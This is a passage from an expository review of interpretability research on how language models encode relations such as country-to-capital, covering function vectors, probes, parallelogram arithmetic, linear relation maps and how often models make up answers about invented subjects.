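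A single pair may still be enough for the method to apply. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector acts like one example pair blended from all the pairs in the original prompt. On factual tasks, Llama-13B reached 68.8% accuracy with a vector made from ten examples, almost the same as with one ordinary example (69.5%) and well below its accuracy with three (86.2%). On other kinds of tasks, though, the vector did clearly better than one example.

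### The relation or only the type of answer

A function vector for capitals could carry the relation, or it could just make capital names more likely while the country's own vector determines which one the model gives, as in the additive account of the Merullo transplant. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that the earlier vector experiments alone don't distinguish a fixed task direction from an operation that depends on the input.

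Todd and colleagues applied the model's final readout to their vectors. The top words for the country-capital vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and those for the plurals vector were plural nouns. Hendel and colleagues also found "Paris", "Madrid" and "London" in their vector, along with "capital", "cities" and "administrative". "Capital" hadn't appeared in the prompt, so the model had apparently identified something about the relation as well as the kind of answer.

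Todd and colleagues tested whether the top words account for the effect by building new vectors that matched only the original vector's 100 most likely words. The new vectors contain information about the type of answer and little else.

| Task | Original function vector | Vector rebuilt from its top 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% |
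| Word to opposite | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% |

Knowing the type of answer barely helps the model find an opposite. "Hot" and "cold" are both adjectives, so raising the scores of adjectives doesn't help it choose "cold". In another of their tests, GPT-J was given a sentence that asks for a word's synonym. It named the opposite 2.4% of the time without the vector for opposites and 52.7% of the time with it. Synonyms and opposites are the same type of answer, so this vector must carry something more specific than the type.

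The type of answer accounts for more of the function vector's effect on capitals than on the other tasks. The rebuilt vector kept about 70% of the original's accuracy, but its results varied between runs by 18.5 percentage points either way, so the true loss could be considerably smaller or larger. The best evidence that function vectors carry a relation therefore comes from opposites, and it shouldn't be extended to capitals without a similar test. That test could again use the choice between "Ankara" and "Istanbul" for Turkey, with one function vector built from examples of capitals and another from examples of largest cities.

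Dong and colleagues provide evidence of what a single vector leaves out. They mixed examples in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C", so that the type of answer depends on the item. According to their theory, a task vector should fail here. In the simplified transformer that they analyse, one example lets the model build only a matrix of the form $W = uv^T$. Then

$$Wx = (v^T x)\,u$$

so every output is a multiple of the same vector $u$. If $W$ turns $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ into $x$, both have to be multiples of $u$. That means $y = cx$ and $x = cy$ for some number $c$, so $c^2 = 1$ and $y$ can only be $x$ or $-x$. A capital letter and its small form are neither equal nor exactly opposite.

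With the vector, Llama-7B got 91% and 99% of the letters right when all examples went in one direction, but 55% when they went both ways, while ordinary prompting with examples got 100%. In the two-way test, the model with the vector could find the right letter but was close to guessing whether to make it a capital. This fits Dong and colleagues' theory, but it equally fits a vector that mostly determines the type of answer. Either way, the model gets information from the examples that a single vector doesn't contain. Dong and colleagues didn't test capital cities in both directions ("Poland → Warsaw, Tokyo → Japan").

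### Changing the format of the prompt

If a vector represents the relation itself, it should stay much the same when the prompt presents the relation in a different way. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.1 by presenting relations such as opposites in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. Function vectors from the multiple-choice prompts clustered separately from the others, whatever the relation.

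Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, regardless of format. They found a few, and they call the sum of those heads' outputs a concept vector. This vector sometimes represented the right relation even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. The researchers normally used five example pairs per prompt. When they varied the number, concept vectors grouped by relation once the prompt had at least two pairs, but still grouped by surface features when it had only one. A factual analogy has only one pair, so the model may never form the more abstract representation of the relation.

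A follow-up paper, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), covers seven relations and four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts. The two kinds of vector also came from mostly different heads, with at most one head in each model ranking in the top ten for both.

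To compare the vectors' effects, they used prompts that mix examples of opposites with examples of translation into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French "salé" and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. They then added vectors for opposites. The table shows which words rose most in probability, in percentage points.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
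|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. So the function vector from French prompts encoded both the relation "opposite" and the output language, French, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded the instruction to begin with a bracket. The concept vector produced "sweet" every time.

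The concept vector had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, even though it looks like strong evidence for an abstract relation inside the model. In the 2025 experiments with Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors produced the right answer in 58% of cases without examples, and concept vectors in 2%. The concept vector can only strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that its heads may detect the relation while other heads apply it, or that they may be a backup that normally contributes little. If they are a backup, a researcher could find capital-of clearly represented at "Warsaw" even though the answer "Beijing" doesn't depend on that representation.

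None of their seven relations links named things such as countries and cities. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, did include capitals and got a more favourable result. Nadaf extracted function vectors from eight wordings of each task, in six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the capital vector gave 66.5% accuracy on the wording it came from and 63.2% on the others. It made no difference whether the original and new wordings had a similar style, such as a question or a formula.

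This contradicts Opiełka and colleagues less than it seems to, because all eight wordings ask for a free answer and so none changes the format as much as multiple choice does. Each wording also names the task, for instance with the word "capital", so the vector didn't have to supply the relation and may only have prompted the model to answer directly. As with the patching by Lee and colleagues, the figures come from the best layer and strength for each case.

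One of Nadaf's results weakens part of the argument from format. Once we know the task, the similarity of two vectors barely helps predict whether one can replace the other. Two nearly perpendicular function vectors could therefore still have the same effect. The words in the "salty" example are better evidence because they show that the vectors had different effects.

### What a probe may be picking up

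A probe trained to detect capital-of at "Warsaw" is not a reliable substitute for the vectors, because it can score well by using something that merely correlates with the relation.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from sermons by Augustine, in which neighbouring phrases often mirror each other. Given one phrase, a probe used the internal vectors of a small Llama 3 model to rank other phrases from the sermon by how likely they were to be parallel to it. The best probe scored 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A baseline that ranked phrases only by their distance in the text scored 0.98, and combining distance with the vectors added practically nothing.

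Parallel phrases usually stand close together, so the probe may have detected little more than closeness. McGovern and colleagues also asked small Llama models to rank the phrases in a prompt, but they listed the candidates in random order to remove clues about position, which the probe still had. The models' scores below 0.2 are therefore weak evidence for the comparison in the paper's title, that models encode far more than their answers show.

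An experiment on stories by Lee and colleagues has a similar problem. They trained probes to tell whether two stories were analogous, and in layers 20 to 30 the probes were right 82.9% of the time. They had chosen the non-analogous stories for the many nouns they shared with the original, while the analogous stories shared few. A probe could therefore do well by detecting only shared words. Counting the shared words would provide the missing baseline.

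The usual control, which trains probes on randomised labels, detects a different error. Nadaf trained probes to predict an object's colour, and the right colour was among their top ten guesses in 82% to 88% of cases. Probes trained on shuffled colours did at least as well, because ten guesses cover most of the common colours. This control wouldn't have revealed the sermon probe's flaw, because shuffling the labels also destroys the link between distance and parallelism.

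A probe at "Warsaw" can predict "capital-of" from the word alone if it has learned which cities are capitals. Keeping B the same and changing A removes this clue. The relation is capital-of in "Poland is to Warsaw" and place of birth in "Marie Curie is to Warsaw", so the probe has to use information that reached "Warsaw" from A. A second classifier given only A would show how much of the probe's success comes from telling a country from a person.

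## Testing whether one operation serves a whole relation

If a model gets from China to Beijing by applying a capital-of operation, the same operation should also take Kenya to Nairobi and Peru to Lima. Researchers can test this without giving the model an analogy. They estimate an operation from some subjects, apply it to others and count how often it produces the right object. The simplest candidate adds a fixed vector to the subject's vector. A more flexible one multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix before adding the fixed vector.

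### Completing a parallelogram

The method that Mikolov and colleagues used on word vectors has a one-line formula:

$$D = C + B - A$$

If the sum is exactly the answer's vector, the four words form the corners of a parallelogram.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Poland is at (1, 1), Warsaw at (2, 4) and China at (6, 2). Warsaw minus Poland is (1, 3), and adding this to China gives (7, 5). No word lies exactly there, so the method picks the nearest one. Beijing, at (7, 4), is 1 unit away, while China is about 3.2 units away, so the answer is "Beijing". If zloty, at (4, 0), replaces Warsaw, the difference becomes (3, −1), the sum becomes (9, 1), and the nearest word is yuan, at (9, 2).

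Some relations can't have this shape. Austria and Germany share an official language, so if one vector $r$ led from each country to "German", we would have

$$\text{Austria} + r = \text{German} = \text{Germany} + r$$

and the two countries would have the same vector. Since the method only needs to land near the right word, it can tolerate some difference between them, but less as more subjects share an object.

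Adding $r$ works even less well for symmetric relations. If it leads from "hot" to "cold" and also from "cold" to "hot", then $2r = 0$, so $r$ is zero and the two words have the same vector. Researchers who represent databases of facts as vectors ran into the same problems. *LineaRE* (2020) notes that a model based on addition represents every symmetric relation by zero, so it can't distinguish them. *RotatE* (2019) notes that this also pushes the related entities together, and avoids the problem by multiplying instead of adding, since multiplying a number by −1 twice restores it. Neither limit affects the relation between countries and their capitals.

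### Parallelograms inside Llama-2-7b

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried the arithmetic on the internal vectors of Llama-2-7b. They ran each country and capital through the model separately, after the words "She travelled to", and saved the vector at the word's last token. Then they computed, for example, Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the result was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. The correct capital was the nearest word for 47% of the capital-city items.

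They suspected that the vectors contain too much besides meaning, such as how a word is spelled or what it rhymes with, and that this distorts the distances. To filter it out, they used attention heads that copy the meaning of words. A head multiplies the vector it reads by two learned matrices, $V$ and then $O$, so the product $OV$ determines what the head takes from that vector. They added up these products for the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads:

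$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

Multiplying every word's vector by $L$ before doing the arithmetic raised accuracy to 80%, about as high as when the model answers such questions after five worked examples. Using the sum of all the model's heads instead gave lower accuracy, so the choice of heads matters. $L$ is the same matrix for every relation, so it can't supply anything specific to capitals. It mainly changes which differences between words count when measuring distance.

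Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, had found these heads by studying how models copy words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They took a head's output from just before the word and tested whether it made the second token, "ax", more likely one step later. If so, the head was probably carrying the whole word and not only the next token. With the strongest of these heads disabled, Llama-2-7b got worse at translation, synonyms and opposites but could still copy nonsense. Disabling the heads that copy single tokens had the reverse effect.

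The arithmetic fails on several tasks:

- Opposites, such as "likely" and "unlikely", fail for the reason given above.
- Finding a word's first letter is many-to-one, since a great many words begin with R.
- Matching national parks to US states is perhaps too complex for the word's vector to encode directly, as Feucht, Wallace and Bau suggest.
- Verb forms such as "dancing" do poorly with the meaning-copying heads. With the token-copying heads, coding − code + dance finds "dancing", and such items reach about 80%, against about 30% on raw vectors.

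When the arithmetic fails on verb forms, the nearest word is often one of the three input words. The candidates evidently included those words, unlike in the classic test, so the 80% can't come merely from Beijing being close to China. The C-only baseline checks for that possibility.

The test is lenient in another respect, because the only candidates are the countries and capitals in the task. Istanbul isn't among them, so a difference that only meant "from a country to a city of that country" would still give the correct answer, Ankara, for Turkey.

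The model processed "Athens", "Greece" and "China" in separate prompts and the researchers did the addition, so the model also never solved an analogy here. On their website, Feucht and colleagues speculate that the difference Athens − Greece may be the same vector that Merullo and colleagues transplanted from the late feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Medium. If so, the model would be doing something like this addition itself, but they haven't tested this idea.

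### A matrix for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, allowed for a more flexible operation. Their linear relation map has one matrix $W$ and one offset $b$ per relation:

$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and the result should match the final vector from which the model predicts the object. Parallelogram arithmetic is the special case where $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged and $b$ is the difference $B - A$. Unlike adding a vector, multiplying by a matrix can discard whatever distinguishes Austria from Germany, and it can swap "hot" and "cold" by reversing the sign of one coordinate.

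They fitted each map as follows:

1. They chose eight subjects and wrote a prompt for each, such as "The capital of France is", with the other seven facts as worked examples.
2. For each prompt, they saved the subject's vector $s_i$ and the model's final vector $F(s_i)$.
3. They computed the Jacobian $J_i$, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in $s_i$ changes slightly.
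4. They averaged over the eight prompts, so that $W$ is the mean of $J_i$ and $b$ is the mean of $F(s_i) - J_i s_i$.

If the vectors were single numbers, this would be drawing a tangent line. For example, if $F(2) = 5$ and the slope there is 3, the map is $R(s) = 3s - 1$. The slope underestimated how much the final vector changes from one subject to another, so the researchers multiplied $W$ by a constant $\beta$, which was 2.25 for their main model, GPT-J.

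They scored each map by applying it to new subjects and measuring how often its top token matched the model's, a share they call faithfulness. Faithfulness measures agreement with the model rather than with the facts, although they only tested subjects for which the model was right. The table gives GPT-J's scores, with ranges where they tried several wordings.

| Relation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
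| Adjective to superlative | 92% to 93% |
| Country to capital | 84% to 87% |
| Athlete to sport | 78% to 81% |
| Person to occupation | 41% to 46% |
| Company to chief executive | under 6% |

The map scored above 60% on almost half of the 47 relations. It failed to link companies to their chief executives even though GPT-J could name the right one for 69 companies, so the model must get to those answers in a way the map doesn't capture. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a model to encode them linearly at a single layer. Addition without the matrix did clearly worse than the full map in all categories, and so did a map applied to the subject's vector before the first layer. The second result fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early layers first add facts about the subject.

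The result for capitals is based on only 24 countries, eight of which were used to fit the map. But Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same contrast in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. There, the map for capitals scored 87.5% and the map for people's fathers scored 7.5%.

### What a high or low score can hide

A map can score well even if it gives the same answer for every subject. When asked which university a person attended, OLMo-3-7B begins its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produced that token would score 59%. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which links linear relations to made-up answers, also warns that a shared default token can inflate faithfulness. When Hernandez and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, so that each map gave the same answer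 for every subject, average faithfulness was still 17%, compared with 59% at their chosen setting.

A low score can also mislead, because a relation may be linear even when the Jacobian method fails. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to reproduce a model's answers to questions about sentences, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. On tense, the probe closely matched the answers of two models for which the Jacobian method had failed. However, the probe learned from thousands of sentences and chose among three tenses, which is far easier than naming a chief executive.

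Even if a fitted map is faithful on new subjects, the model may still be using a list of facts rather than a shared operation. Suppose the layers above the subject's vector only multiplied by the matrix $M$, which stores a separate term for each country and its capital. Their Jacobian would be $M$, whichever eight countries the researchers used. The fitted map would be perfectly faithful and would contain the term for China even if China was not among the eight, because the Jacobian comes from the model's own weights and not just from eight example answers. This case is extreme, since real layers are not linear.

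A map trained only on pairs of subjects and objects avoids this problem, since it can't have seen the entry for a country left out of its training. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, trained such maps for 79 relations. On new subjects, the maps gave the correct object 42% of the time on average, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common object. They beat that guess for 49 relations and tied with it for eight. The maps do generalise, but much less well than the 87% for capitals. The frozen feed-forward layer of Ravfogel and colleagues, which handled newly invented facts, is still the cleanest evidence of a shared operation, though only in a very small model.

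Hernandez and colleagues also ran their maps backwards to change the model's answers. For example, GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To get "guitar", they took the final vectors $o$ for "trumpet" and $o'$ for "guitar" and changed the subject's vector by

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

The edits used an approximate inverse because the exact one amplifies noise. They produced the intended answer in 81% of cases on average and in 92% to 94% for capitals. These results are better evidence than faithfulness because the edits change what the running model does. They show that later layers respond to the part of the subject's vector that the map reads. However, $o'$ came from another musician, Cat Stevens, and the edit may have made the vector resemble his in general. Asking the edited model where Miles Davis was born would help show whether only the instrument had changed.

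### The relation or a broader property

A map that works for new countries might still not encode capital-of. To test how specific their maps are, Christ and colleagues applied each one to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the stereotypical gender of occupations, university degrees and character traits were nearly interchangeable, scoring around 65% in every combination, although a map that encodes only the gender of occupations should be useless for degrees. (Christ and colleagues score a map against the true object, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues.) The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Maps for relations whose objects are countries also worked for one another.

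Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than individual relations. The gender example is weaker evidence than it appears, because there are only two likely answers. Some overlaps are also unrelated to meaning. The map for a word's first letter works for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

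Their attempt to produce maps for relations not used in training gives better support. They trained one compact network to generate the maps for many relations, then used it to generate the map for a new one. This succeeded only when the new relation was so close to one used in training that the two maps were practically interchangeable, except in arithmetic. After training on relations such as "number plus 6", the network produced maps for new arithmetic relations that were right 96% of the time. That makes sense, because adding 7 follows from adding 6 by a rule, and no similar rule connects the relation between a country and its capital to the relation between a country and its currency.

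The map for capitals might encode "capital of this country" or only "city in this country". Applying it to largest cities would do little to settle which, because most capitals are also their country's largest city. Rohweder and colleagues therefore used 22 countries, such as Turkey, whose capital isn't their largest city. They split each map into its constant part, $b$, and its subject part, $\beta Ws$, and swapped the parts between the capital and largest-city maps. The last column shows how often the combined map gave the answer for the relation that supplied the constant part.

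| Constant part | Subject part | Right answers out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Capital | 12 |
| Capital | Largest city | 12 |
| Largest city | Largest city | 12 |
| Largest city | Capital | 8 |
| Either one | None | 0 |

Combining the constant part for capitals with the subject part for largest cities produced as many capitals as before. If the constant part meant only "some city", the combination should have produced largest cities instead. So the constant part seems to carry the relation, and the subject part the information about the country. The transplants by Merullo and colleagues had left open whether a fixed vector for capitals can do more than raise the scores of all cities, and this result supports the idea that it can. But the complete map found only 12 of the 22 capitals, while the model could name all 22. Rohweder and colleagues also recombined the parts of a fitted approximation,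 without changing anything in the running model.

A map's success may depend more on the subject's vector than on the relation. For 28 relations, Rohweder and colleagues built a readout from the prompt "[subject] is known for", which mentions no relation, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer. The higher the typical rank, the more faithful the relation's map tended to be, with a correlation of 0.74. So the map for capitals may work well because a country's vector already makes its capital prominent, and the map for fathers may work badly because few people are known for their father. There are exceptions, such as the gender of first names, where the map can succeed just by choosing between two answers.

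### Good analogies and the models' own vectors

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, used word vectors from outside the models. They compared the models' answers with GloVe, a set of vectors calculated from how often words occur together in web text. They gave 846 unfinished analogies to six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and took people's completions from an earlier study. Another 390 people rated how similar the relation between C and D was to the one between A and B.

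Raters preferred completions that came closer to forming a parallelogram in GloVe. When a model's completions fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, the model also tended to get higher ratings. Greater similarity to C was not associated with higher ratings and, if anything, went with lower ones.

To see how well each rule predicts the words the models actually produce, Liu and colleagues ranked all 2.2 million GloVe words under each one and found where the models' completions fell. On average, the completions ranked about 13,000 places higher by similarity to C alone than by the parallelogram. This average exaggerates the difference, because 1% of the completions account for 80% of the parallelogram's average rank. More of the completions were among the first 80 or so candidates by the parallelogram than by similarity to C. But the parallelogram's top-ranked word matched the actual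 completion only 6.3% of the time, so the rule is not a precise account of how the models answer.

Liu and colleagues then measured the same parallelograms in the internal vectors of the four models with public weights. The parallelograms predicted the human ratings only weakly, with standardised coefficients between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. Vectors taken from the full analogy predicted the ratings even less well than vectors for isolated words, although one might expect the relation to show most clearly in the full analogy. Liu and colleagues conclude that a parallelogram can describe good analogies without being how a model produces them.

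The weak result doesn't show that the models lack parallelograms. Liu and colleagues used raw vectors, and Feucht, Wallace and Bau had found that many parallelograms appear only after their transformation. Most of the 846 items also concern general relations, such as "flower is to tulip", and the result could be different for capitals. The GloVe result is more instructive because the models' better answers fit parallelograms in vectors that aren't part of any of the models. A good fit between answers and geometry therefore can't by itself show how a model got its answers.

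Even when an operation on a model's internal vectors can produce the right answer, the model's own answer may not depend on it. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeat a false statement, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then ask the model to complete it again. GPT-J gave the true answer in only 2% of cases. But when they applied the relation's map to the subject's vector, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time. In the example, this means applying the capital-city map to the vector at "England" to get "London".

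In the Warsaw analogy, a capital map might likewise produce "Beijing" from the vector at "China" whether the model used the first pair or answered by association. To tell which the model did, researchers would again have to swap the relation in the running model, here by replacing the constant part of the capital map with that of the currency map.

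## Why firmly stored facts may be answered differently

Linear relation maps work far better for capitals than for chief executives, seemingly in part because training text mentions facts about capitals more often. This complicates the case of Beijing, because frequent mention also produces the association shortcut.

### How often the two words appear together

In 2025, Merullo, Noah Smith, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yanai Elazar studied whether a relation's linear map works better when its subjects and objects appear together more often in the training text. They needed access to that text, so they chose GPT-J and two versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data. For about 25 factual relations, they searched some two trillion tokens and counted how often each subject and its object occurred in the same training sequence. A sequence containing "China" and "Beijing"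 counted even without a statement that Beijing is China's capital.

The main test of the maps was editing, as in the experiment that changed Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar. The more often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together on average, the more often the edits succeeded (a correlation of 0.82). Success correlated less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59) occurred overall. The edits worked more than 90% of the time when the average number of joint occurrences was above about 1,100 for GPT-J, 2,000 for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters and 4,400 for the one with 1 billion. Larger models may need fewer repetitions, but three models are too few to establish that.

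In a copy of OLMo saved after only 41 billion training tokens, a small part of the total, relations that had already passed the threshold tended to have good maps. So the number of joint occurrences seems to matter more than how far training has progressed.

A model can store the facts of a relation without having a good linear map for it. With five worked examples, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits succeeded. A star and its constellation occurred together about 21 times on average. The model had evidently learned most of these rare facts, but apparently without a single linear map that works for all of them.

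These correlations are between averages for whole relations, so they don't show that the capital map doesn't cover rarely mentioned countries. Merullo and his earlier co-authors had given that explanation for some of the 37% of capitals that their transplant left unchanged. Testing it would require comparing common and rare countries within the same relation.

Frequency alone may also not be enough. The 2026 theoretical paper *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* shows, under simplifying assumptions, that next-word training favours linear structure for whatever is both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, the two quantities multiply. If this carries over to factual relations, a pair of words that often occur together would contribute little to that structure when neither helps the model predict what comes next.

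### The same repetition builds a shortcut

Every training sequence that contains both "China" and "Beijing" can also strengthen a direct link between the two words. Frequency therefore makes the model more likely to have a clean capital-of operation, but less likely to need it to answer "Beijing". So we can't tell from a fact's frequency whether the direct link or the operation produced the answer.

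The shortcut filter that Lee and colleagues used probably removes many of the most frequent facts, so the remaining ones may come disproportionately from relations for which the model has no good map. If so, the filtered analogies understate how cleanly a model can apply a relation. In unfiltered analogies about capitals, by contrast, the model may have a very good map and still not use it.

Changing "Warsaw" to "zloty" avoids this selection, but frequency still affects the result. Comparing probabilities as well as answers therefore matters most for these well-known facts.

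### When each fact has to be looked up separately

Among the linear maps fitted to GPT-J, the one for athletes' sports worked well, although thousands of athletes share a sport, and the one for chief executives failed, although that relation is close to one-to-one. These results don't fit what Merullo's earlier team had suggested, that a shared step needs a one-to-one relation, in which case a relation like a person's father might need separate entries.

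The number of possible answers looks more relevant. A professional athlete plays one of a few dozen sports, while a chief executive or a father could have almost any name. Still, work on athletes shows that a model needs to store each fact even when there are few possible answers.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in its *Fact Finding* posts of late 2023, studied how Pythia-2.8b recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They selected 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They then removed or simplified parts of the model and checked how many sports it still got right. This left three stages:

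1. In the first two layers, attention brings the parts of the name together, so that the vector at "Jordan" also contains "Michael".
2. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector that contains facts about the person, including the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers, above all one in layer 16, read the sport from that vector and carry it to the final position.

The last stage applies the same operation to every athlete. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a single linear map for all 1,500 athletes, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They computed the map from the weights of that one head and the unembedding matrix.

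The second stage, by contrast, is close to pure lookup. "Tim" and "Duncan" are each part of many names, so the model has to recognise the combination. Learning that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help it work out that George Brett played baseball. The lookup also doesn't depend on the question. When the model saw only an athlete's name, the map could still extract the sport fairly accurately from the resulting vector.

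The team tried to explain how the feed-forward layers store the athletes' sports, but reported that it largely failed. One hypothesis was that the first of these layers assign each name an arbitrary code, which the next layers look up. If so, a probe should not be able to read the sport from the coded vectors, but the probe's accuracy improved steadily through those layers. The team came to suspect that there may be little to explain, because unrelated facts have no pattern that training could exploit. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one model and three sports.

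Hernandez and colleagues fitted their maps to vectors in a middle layer, after this kind of lookup would have finished. The model could therefore store each athlete's sport separately and one map could still work for every athlete, because the map only has to extract what earlier layers have retrieved. Something similar may happen with capitals, although the lookup could begin earlier. A country's name is often a single token, and Lv and colleagues could read some capitals from a country's vector before the first layer.

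The model may handle facts about fathers and chief executives differently because its early layers don't add them to the subject's vector in a readable form. It might instead retrieve a father's name in later layers, once information about the question has arrived. This would agree with Rohweder and colleagues' finding that maps work best when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent. But this is a conjecture, since the Google DeepMind team studied only sports.

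### When the answer requires a fact in between

Some relations take more than one step to apply. To complete "Oakland is to Sacramento as Dallas is to", a person would work out that Sacramento is the capital of the state containing Oakland, recall that Dallas is in Texas, and then recall the capital of Texas. A model might do the same, or it might use a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

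In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues proposed a reason why models often fail at such two-step questions. The model first finds the intermediate fact, here Texas, at the position of the place or person that the question names. The second step, from Texas to Austin, happens in later layers at the last position. If Texas becomes available too late, the remaining layers may not contain what the model needs for that step. When the researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, up to 66% of the wrong answers became right for at least one choice of layers. Trying many choices inflates this figure, as it did in the repairs by Lee and colleagues.

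*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a substitute made of 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, and computed an attribution graph. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to support "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the graph contains a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

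Since the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by changing the features in the real model:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features that favour capitals in general. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features that favour capitals made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento".

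The first two results resemble the division that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, where one part of the model makes capitals in general more likely and another supplies information about the subject. The last result is strong evidence that the model uses Texas as a step towards answering Austin. It doesn't show how much the direct path contributes, because a large enough push towards California can outweigh an association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes.

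*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a broader test of 100 questions of this kind, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automated procedure found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing these features made the right answer less probable and doubling them made it more probable, even on questions the model had initially got wrong. In some of those failures, the model had apparently represented the right state or country, but too weakly to answer correctly.

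The Gemma model that Zahedi and colleagues studied shows a similar pattern. On 25 questions about US cities that the model answered correctly, the Jacobian lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of cases, typically with the state at layer 23 and the capital at layer 27. This order is weaker evidence than the researchers' edits at the city's name, because the model doesn't compute the capital from the state at the last position.

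Answering a two-step question depends on two stored facts, so a firm link between Texas and Austin doesn't help if the model fails to get from Dallas to Texas. A direct association between Dallas and Austin can make up for the missing step, but presumably only for pairs of cities that often appear together.

### How a shared operation can answer without a fact

The matrix $M$ from the beginning can return zero for a country it doesn't contain, but a shared operation still produces an answer. Suppose the fixed vector in the invented table for China and Kenya is applied to a made-up country whose vector favours no city. It adds 5 points to "Warsaw" and 4 each to "Beijing" and "Nairobi", so the model answers "Warsaw". This answer is of the right type but isn't based on any fact about the country.

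In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, first posted in January 2026, Yuetian Lu and colleagues tested whether language models do something like this. They took 15 relations and invented 200 subjects for each, such as a landmark called Tedoso Hall and a company called Dalete Systems. They searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for all 3,000 subjects and found possible matches for only five, all superheroes. They then asked four models about these subjects and used another model to sort the replies into refusals and made-up answers. A hand check of 200 sampled replies confirmed all of that model's labels.

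To measure how linear each relation is, they used real subjects. They fitted a linear map to three quarters of the known pairs, this time by regression, and tested it on the rest. If $s_j$ is a subject's vector, $o_j$ its object's vector and $\hat{o}_j$ the map's prediction, the score is the average of

$$\cos(\hat{o}_j, o_j) - \cos(s_j, o_j)$$

over the test pairs. If a subject's vector has a cosine of 0.2 with its object's vector and the map raises this to 0.9, that pair contributes 0.7. Subtracting the second term ensures that the map gets no credit for similarity that was there already. In the examples that the paper lists, the score was 0.62 for a company's chief executive, 0.69 for a person's father and 0.94 for a landmark's country. Across 28 relations it closely tracked the faithfulness score that Hernandez and colleagues had introduced, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90.

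All four models answered more often, instead of refusing, when the relation was more linear. The table shows the correlations and how the share of made-up answers changed with the instructions.

| Model | Correlation with linearity | Made-up answers: told to reply in a short phrase | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
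| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

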